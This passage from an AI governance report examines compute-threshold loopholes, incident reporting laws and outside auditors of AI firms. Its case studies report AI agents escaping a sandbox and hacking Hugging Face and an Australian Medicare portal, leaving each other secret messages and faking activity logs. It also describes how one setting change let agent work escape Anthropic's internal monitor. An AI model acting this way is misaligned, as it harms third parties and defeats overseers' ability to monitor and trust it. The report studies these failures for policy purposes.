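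A larger gap may arise with small models made from large ones. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, the computing used to train the large model counts toward the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But if the large model only generates synthetic training data, only the computing used to generate that data is added. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the synthetic text 5 × 10^23 and the small model 6 × 10^24, the total is more than 2 × 10^26 under the distillation rule but only 6.5 × 10^24 under the synthetic data rule, and in the second case no notice is due. Training a small model on a large model's written answers could plausibly fit either description.

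Developers may choose their own method of estimating training compute, so even an honest count involves discretion. A hardware-based estimate, for instance, depends on the share of maximum speed that the chips achieve. If 10,000 chips with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second run for 30 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of maximum speed and 9.1 × 10^24 at 35%. A verifier might not be able to tell which percentage is right without the developer's logs.

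These methods mostly help developers that are already close to the threshold. A company spending 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to divide its training into more than 50 parts. It would gain more from a higher threshold, a successful contest or a delay.

The Commission's rule about later development prevents developers from splitting a training run to avoid notification, but it also lets some developers delay notification. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppose a developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model released in July 2025, then used another 6 × 10^25 to improve it and launched the result in late 2026 under a new name. If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission regards them as one model, so the new release can still use the 2027 deadline. The Commission chose this rule because it could find no clear boundary between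 versions, and it acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

### Who can check in Brussels

The Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, and it used these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it questioned developers, which it didn't name, about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, sees the requests as a sign of active enforcement.

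In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office hardly controls the definitions it uses to enforce the law, since developers partly decide what counts as a frontier model or a conclusive test. Lena proposes that developers disclose these choices in a common public format. Outsiders could then compare developers' choices, but someone would still need access to the records to check whether a disclosure was true.

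Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no deadline. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German outlet heise that the Commission also declined in September to say which versions of advanced models were available in the EU. The delay in publishing the list may have ordinary causes. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, some developers may be contesting their classification, and others may have until 2027 to comply.

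Outside researchers already estimate how much computing went into well-known models, so they could use a list to notice within days that a large model was missing. Without one, they can't tell whether the model's developer failed to notify, won its argument with the Commission or has longer to comply.

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, so outsiders can count how many summaries are missing. Nobody outside the Commission could make a similar count of missing notifications. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August and judged that another 20 models should have had one. On that preliminary count, about a third were missing. Mondaq reports that the AI Office later wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal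 talks about compliance.

### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The Hiroshima Process is an effort by the G7 group of rich democracies to agree on principles for advanced AI. In 2023 it produced a code of conduct for developers. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited organisations to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and it publishes the answers.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller participants, one of them a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did not take part. Developers face no penalty for staying out, and the OECD has no power to inspect those that file.

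Developers that take part in the OECD scheme describe their general practices, such as how they assess risks, and don't have to submit an entry for each model or training run. They can usually answer truthfully without revealing much. Since they can also decline to take part, they have little reason to influence the officials who run the scheme.

Publication lets researchers check a developer's answers against its other documents or what former employees say. Outsiders couldn't do this with the American reports, which were compulsory but confidential. But the published filings are voluntary, and a developer that expects embarrassing comparisons probably won't submit one.

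### What missile notices have that AI notices lack

Rival states have exchanged short notices about dangerous activities for decades. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

Each side can check the other's notices without entering its territory. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a large rocket soon after launch, so the other side would quickly discover a missing or misleading notice. The country launching the missile also has its own reason to be accurate, because its rival might otherwise mistake a test for an attack. Notification can also outlast more demanding measures. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which provided for inspections,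 but said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

An accurate notice can still fail to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. An AI registry could fail the same way if the office that received a notice never passed it to anyone who could assess the model.

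Training runs are much harder to observe than missiles, because satellites can't show what a data centre's chips compute. Developers also have less reason to give notice, because telling a rival government about a training run may reveal commercial or military plans, and keeping quiet carries no immediate danger comparable to a nuclear war started by mistake.

A model's release, like a missile launch, is visible to everyone, so a duty to register models before release is easier to check than a duty to announce their training. But a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use. The European Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. Models built and used only for scientific research fall outside the EU AI Act. A developer could describe an internal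 model as a research tool, and without a release, few people outside the company would know about the model and be able to question that description.

### Repeal and silence

So far, missing disclosures have been a more common failure than repeal. Of the five instruments, only the American duty has been repealed. But some leading developers stayed out of the OECD's first round, many companies missed the European deadline for training-data summaries, and the Commission seems not to have published its list of models. These cases probably understate the problem, since an undeclared training run may leave no public trace. Missing disclosures aren't always a sign of capture, because a firm may have misunderstood the law or an office may be short of staff.

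Repeal does more damage when it happens. Trump's order ended all the compulsory federal reports at once in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. China's filing requirements seem safe from repeal because the government uses them to control speech.

Capture is hardest at the steps where outsiders can see both the event and the filing. A developer can't easily persuade an official to overlook a popular chatbot's absence from a public register, because customers, rivals and researchers can see it too. The count of training operations is much easier to manipulate, since the developer chooses the method and holds the logs. Decisions on contested classifications are also vulnerable to capture, because the developer makes its case to the Commission in private and the Commission doesn't have to hear from the other side.

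Publishing the European list, with a short reason whenever the Commission accepts a developer's argument, would cost very little and make those decisions harder to influence improperly. It would not address a false count, which can be disproved only with the developer's logs or evidence from the chips.

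## Incident reporting

Unlike a registry entry, an incident report is due only when something has gone wrong, and often only the developer knows. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. These breaches tested how much governments would learn when the firm decided whether to tell them.

### From an event to a published report

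Somebody has to detect an incident before it can be reported. If it happens on the developer's own machines, the developer decides which logs to keep and how closely to read them, so it can miss the incident through carelessness or by choice. A victim may notice an attack independently but not know whose model carried it out.

The developer's lawyers usually judge whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. An authority can overrule them only if it learns of the event from another source. Executives can also delay the filing, although employees and outsiders may be able to report the event themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets members of the public file reports and bars developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

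The office that receives incident reports has to triage them, or decide which need attention first, and it can give a serious report low priority. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists triage among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

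Officials also control who else learns of an incident. California officials may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Foreign governments are not on the list. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the EU's AI Act allows wider sharing with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

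Few incident reports are likely to reach the public. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain California's through a public records request and that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's emergency office will write a yearly summary that omits the developers' names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Filing a report therefore transfers most of the control over the information from the developer to the government that receives it, so a home state that wants to protect a firm can do so even when the firm has reported honestly.

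### The duties compared

The table covers four legal duties and a voluntary template from the OECD.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
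| EU, high-risk systems (main duties start December 2027 or August 2028) | The same kinds of harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulators | Confidential | Set by each member state |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly anonymous summary | $1 million per violation |
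| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Mostly confidential | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| OECD common reporting framework (voluntary) | Any event that a user of the template classes as an AI incident | None | Whichever body uses the template | Depends on that body | None |

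The OECD published its template for reporting AI incidents in 2025, separately from its questionnaire on developers' safety practices. The template sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which would help officials compare records from different countries.

The American laws have short deadlines but narrow triggers. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that causes death or injury;
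- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of the four criteria can apply before anyone has been hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would already know about most incidents serious enough to meet the other three.

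In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that a version of New York's bill covered events providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final law uses California's narrower definition, so its 72-hour deadline will apply to fewer events.

A firm can also comply without revealing much. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say how long it took to notice the incident, or whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate. They would also accept simpler, periodic reports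 on less urgent incidents, which would reduce the burden of a wider definition.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

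The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

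Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that SB 53 arguably didn't cover the breach. If the agents had simply used every available means to finish the task, they might not have deceived anyone. The damage also fell far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the law counts as catastrophic. The law excludes safety tests only if they are designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking.

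On 10 August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. It also suggests that a developer could file a false report in good faith, because its own logs might be wrong.

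METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to, on terms that excluded some questions. Members of Congress had demanded key records from the company with little success. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

None of this proves capture. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California officials did not think it had to. Those officials seem to have applied the statute as written. The definition is the more important weakness, and legislators adopted it after industry had helped defeat a tougher bill.

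The EU probably comes closest to covering such a breach. Its code of practice gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and one of the models had not been released, so a developer could dispute that it had to report the breach.

California has started to reconsider its threshold. In August, OpenAI asked the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom told two agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, the state published wide-ranging recommendations for AI safety legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With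 Framework*, 2026). The recommendations will change what firms must report only if legislators enact them.

### The Australian portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

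OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of test and training runs, had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

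OpenAI wasn't legally required to tell Australia about the breach. Its email described the vulnerability, offered a briefing and said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but OpenAI sent it to a public inbox, which was a poor way to notify a government of a breach. According to a report carried by HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, before the government had been formally told. Altman later acknowledged "problems with protocols", according to the BBC, as cited by Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

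California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have applied, because the breach hurt nobody and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, but to California's government rather than Australia's. The deadline runs from discovery, so the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach would not have counted, and a developer that reads fewer logs will find fewer incidents that it has to report.

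OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator able to impose large penalties and evaluate models itself. The evaluations matter because a regulator that only receives reports would still have depended on OpenAI in this case, as the published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia had noticed the breach on its own.

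### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer knows that its agent has broken into another company's network. Reporting the breach would cost it $30 million in lawsuits, lost customers and paused tests. If it kept quiet and someone else exposed the breach, it would lose the same $30 million, plus a $1 million fine and another $20 million because customers would trust it less.

30 ÷ (30 + 1 + 20) = 0.59

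Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 59%. A fine of $100 million would lower that figure to 20%.

Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. Exposure seems to have been much less likely in the Australian case, but OpenAI reported it anyway. The company may have wanted to do the right thing, or the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face breach may have made it more cautious. One honest report is weak evidence of how many other breaches developers have found and not reported.

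A larger fine pushes developers to report an incident only if there is some chance of exposure and the law clearly covers the incident. Governments can make exposure more likely by improving the security logs on their own systems, which would also give them evidence that developers do not control.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese and American statements were similar, except that the White House used "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

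On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It was still not working when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

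The main result Bessent announced was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent did not mention progress on the incident channel in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

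The two governments have good reasons to keep their messages private. Suppose an American developer's agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Washington could quickly explain privately that it had not ordered an attack, and Beijing could accept the explanation without looking weak at home. A public notice might also reveal the flaw that let the agent in, before anyone could fix it. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the United States used its hotline with the Soviet Union to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

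But private reports let the two governments protect their own firms. If each had an embarrassing incident to hide, they could agree to say nothing, and a third country running the same vulnerable software would receive no warning. As long as "incident" is undefined, neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement, and that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a similar voluntary arrangement in Europe.

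Washington also depends on what American developers tell it. They have no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so Washington might have nothing to send Beijing until a developer volunteered a report. A confidential channel would be less open to abuse if both governments also had to warn any third country whose systems were affected, and to publish an account once the danger had passed.

### Nuclear accidents

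States have accepted a duty of this kind for nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies to accidents that have released radioactive material, or are likely to, when the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, which also informs others. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send further details as they become available. It can supply some information in confidence. The convention sets no penalties,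 and reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Governments can ignore even this modest duty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident and no country admitted responsibility. The levels in other countries were too low to endanger anyone's health, so Russia may not have had a legal duty to notify even if the plant was the source. The case shows how a reporting threshold can protect a state that applies it to itself.

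Still, everybody knew that something had happened, because monitors in dozens of countries had measured it. AI incidents rarely leave evidence that so many governments can detect. Australia apparently did not notice an intruder in its own system for almost three months. An AI convention would therefore depend more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does, and governments would have more to gain from sharing the security logs that might reveal an intrusion.

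### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

American aviation regulators invited pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Many distrusted a system run by the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate investigation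 board, which can obtain records and publishes its findings.

Aviation protects people who report near misses and investigates serious harm in public. Under California's AI law, by contrast, developers must report mainly after somebody has died or been injured, the state keeps those reports confidential, and most near misses never have to be reported. An incident report could reveal trade secrets or show other attackers how to break in, which justifies withholding technical details for a time but not hiding that a serious incident happened.

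Protected reports would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but so few companies build the most advanced models that a description of an incident might identify the developer. Individual engineers could still use a confidential system, run by a body that neither employs nor regulates them, to report near misses that their managers preferred to keep quiet.

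Protection for companies needs tighter limits. According to HeadTopics, the Australian review expects firms that report promptly to receive some protection from penalties. This could persuade a developer to report a breach that nobody else would have discovered. But if the protection also covered serious harm, a firm that had ignored repeated warnings could avoid most penalties by reporting on time. Australia could follow the aviation rule by excluding serious harm and deliberate violations, and could require firms to hand over their logs before receiving any protection.

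## Outside auditors and evaluators of AI firms

An outside auditor can look for weaknesses before they cause an incident and check the developer's claims against its logs, models and staff. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what an AI system can do, some test for harmful behaviour, and others assess the company's safety procedures.

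An auditor needs to be paid, appointed and given access, and each of these needs can make it dependent on the firm it checks. If the developer pays, the auditor may lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. If the developer chooses the auditor, it can look for a lenient one. If the developer grants access, it decides what the auditor sees and whether to invite it back.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) warns that AI developers can now shop for evaluators in the same way.

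A firm can influence an evaluator through access as well as money. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, they planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its emphasis and tone after the company commented. They stood by their findings but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and edited the report.

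### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a remedy for the problems that arise when firms choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the more polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

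Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters improved. The legal limits had not changed, so honest reports seem to have made them more effective.

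This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired can corrupt an audit market, and that a regulator can repair one. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Which parts would work for AI

The common pool would be the easiest part to copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a fund. The fund's administrator would choose evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. American drug companies have similarly paid fees since 1992 to help fund government reviews of their products.

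Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would help less, because there are few developers and few qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators have worked with developers' staff, know them socially and share their views about which AI risks matter. Choosing at random among three such evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but all three might overlook the same problem. Evaluators would also assess the same few developers repeatedly, which would give both sides a reason to stay on good terms.

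Attempts to protect trade secrets could make evaluators even more dependent on the companies they evaluate. Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If five developers each wanted a permanent team and the ban applied to whole organisations, they would need five qualified organisations, each with one such client. An evaluator that lost its client by offending it could not replace that client until another developer changed evaluators.

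Repeat checks are harder for AI than for pollution, where a technician can measure the same chimney again. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which evaluators ran it. Two competent, honest teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

Suppose an evaluator would earn $3 million in extra work by giving a developer a false clean report, but would lose $50 million in future business if the report were proved false. If repeat checks have an 8% chance of proving it false, the expected loss is $4 million, which is more than the evaluator would gain by lying. If honest disagreement is so common that the chance falls to 2%, the expected loss is only $1 million and lying becomes profitable. Repeat checks would work best on narrower factual questions, such as whether a developer's monitoring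 system records everything its AI agents do.

The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence about access, because the audits were already compulsory and an auditor could measure a factory's emissions without understanding its trade secrets. An AI evaluator may need the developer's internal models, logs and engineers, so it could still depend on the developer even if someone else appointed and paid it.

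### A simulation of evaluator capture

An evaluator can distort results without lying about any of them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. The evaluator publishes scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and customers use these scores when choosing a developer.

In one experiment, this evaluator became a business that sold developers extra attempts at a test and counted only the best result. Paying developers also got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. Some developers received an allowance from a parent company to spend on attempts.

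Extra attempts raise a score even if the model doesn't improve, because each result contains some random error. Dave and colleagues approximate the effect as:

expected best score ≈ true score + σ × √(2 ln N)

Here N is the number of attempts and σ is the typical size of the error. For ten attempts, the approximation gives an increase of about 2.1σ, but it is too high when N is small. The exact increase for normally distributed errors is about 1.5σ, which could still change the order of closely matched developers.

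The researchers compared the market with and without this business model. In two pairs of runs, language models made the decisions for developers, investors and the regulator. With the business model, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly, and one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety. Market concentration fell in these runs but rose in 30 runs in which the participants followed fixed rules. Dave and colleagues say neither result on concentration is established.

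The simulation shows that selling attempts and early information could distort scores, but not how often this happens. The researchers made early access valuable enough for its effect to stand out from random variation, and they removed the usual delay in publishing scores. Real evaluators may offer smaller advantages, or none. In at least one comparable case, Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. But a leaderboard ranks products for customers, and a safety audit might work quite differently.

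### Laws and promises in 2026

American lawmakers have taken an interest in independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Most new arrangements still leave developers considerable control over their evaluators.

| Arrangement | Status in autumn 2026 | Who pays and chooses | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer hires a "competent" and "financially independent" auditor | Large developers must undergo an audit |
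| California SB 813 | Enacted; IVOs need state designation by 2028 | Whoever commissions an evaluation | No duty to undergo an evaluation |
| Federal discussion draft | Released in June; not law | A federal agency would license the IVOs | Developers would face audits twice a year |
| White House Accord | Signed in September; voluntary | Left to the companies | Left to the companies |
| METR at Anthropic | Started by October; voluntary | Anthropic selected METR | Set by Anthropic, with some exclusions |

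SB 315 is the strongest of these on access, because large developers can't refuse an audit, but it requires them to "retain" their own auditor. Its requirement of financial independence would probably rule out an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It would do less about an auditor that wanted to be rehired the next year.

California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws may help customers avoid unqualified auditors, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to commission an evaluation.

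The federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license IVOs to assess advanced models for catastrophic risks. A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would also require assessments every six months by licensed IVOs. Congress had passed neither by October. Licensing would limit whom a developer could hire, but it wouldn't by itself stop the developer from choosing the most lenient licensed IVO.

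The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without fear that a rich developer would sue, but a careless evaluator that missed an obvious danger would be protected too. Connecticut's pilot scheme for up to five IVOs creates a different risk. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which gives them a good reason to take part but also makes a false clean report more valuable.

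In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Reuters notes that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep its promise by giving a friendly evaluator very little to examine.

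### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators usually test a model through a remote connection, so they see its answers but little of the company that develops it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, normally in the developer's offices.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, so an agent's work could escape monitoring altogether. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers would almost certainly have missed this flaw.

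Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

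These terms are better than those for newer evaluators. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. There are sensible reasons to build trust gradually, but an evaluator hoping for more access and freedom may hesitate to criticise the company that grants them.

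According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR has a contract with Anthropic but no public authority.

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may also become too sympathetic to them. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues outside the developer's offices regularly review the embedded team's findings. This could be difficult at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice if its team has become too lenient.

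### The case for private auditors

Supporters of IVOs argue that governments lack the staff and technical knowledge to examine every important AI system, and that companies can't credibly judge themselves. Specialised private bodies could do this work and change their methods faster than legislators can change a law. Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to an evaluation foundation, also want IVOs to examine ordinary uses such as hiring and education, where a model's effects depend on who uses it and how.

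Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial information. It argues that evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions.

Firms may also prefer a private auditor to a government inspector because they expect to influence the auditor more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have become more flexible.

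An evaluator that can't publish may still help the developer fix a problem. But other governments and the public would have to trust the developer to act, and they couldn't tell unpublished warnings from clean audits. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with the evaluator in control of the text and free to say whether redactions affect its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would also allow an IVO to report that it had too little evidence to reach a finding, so that a developer couldn't pass just by withholding records.

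### If the licensing agency is political

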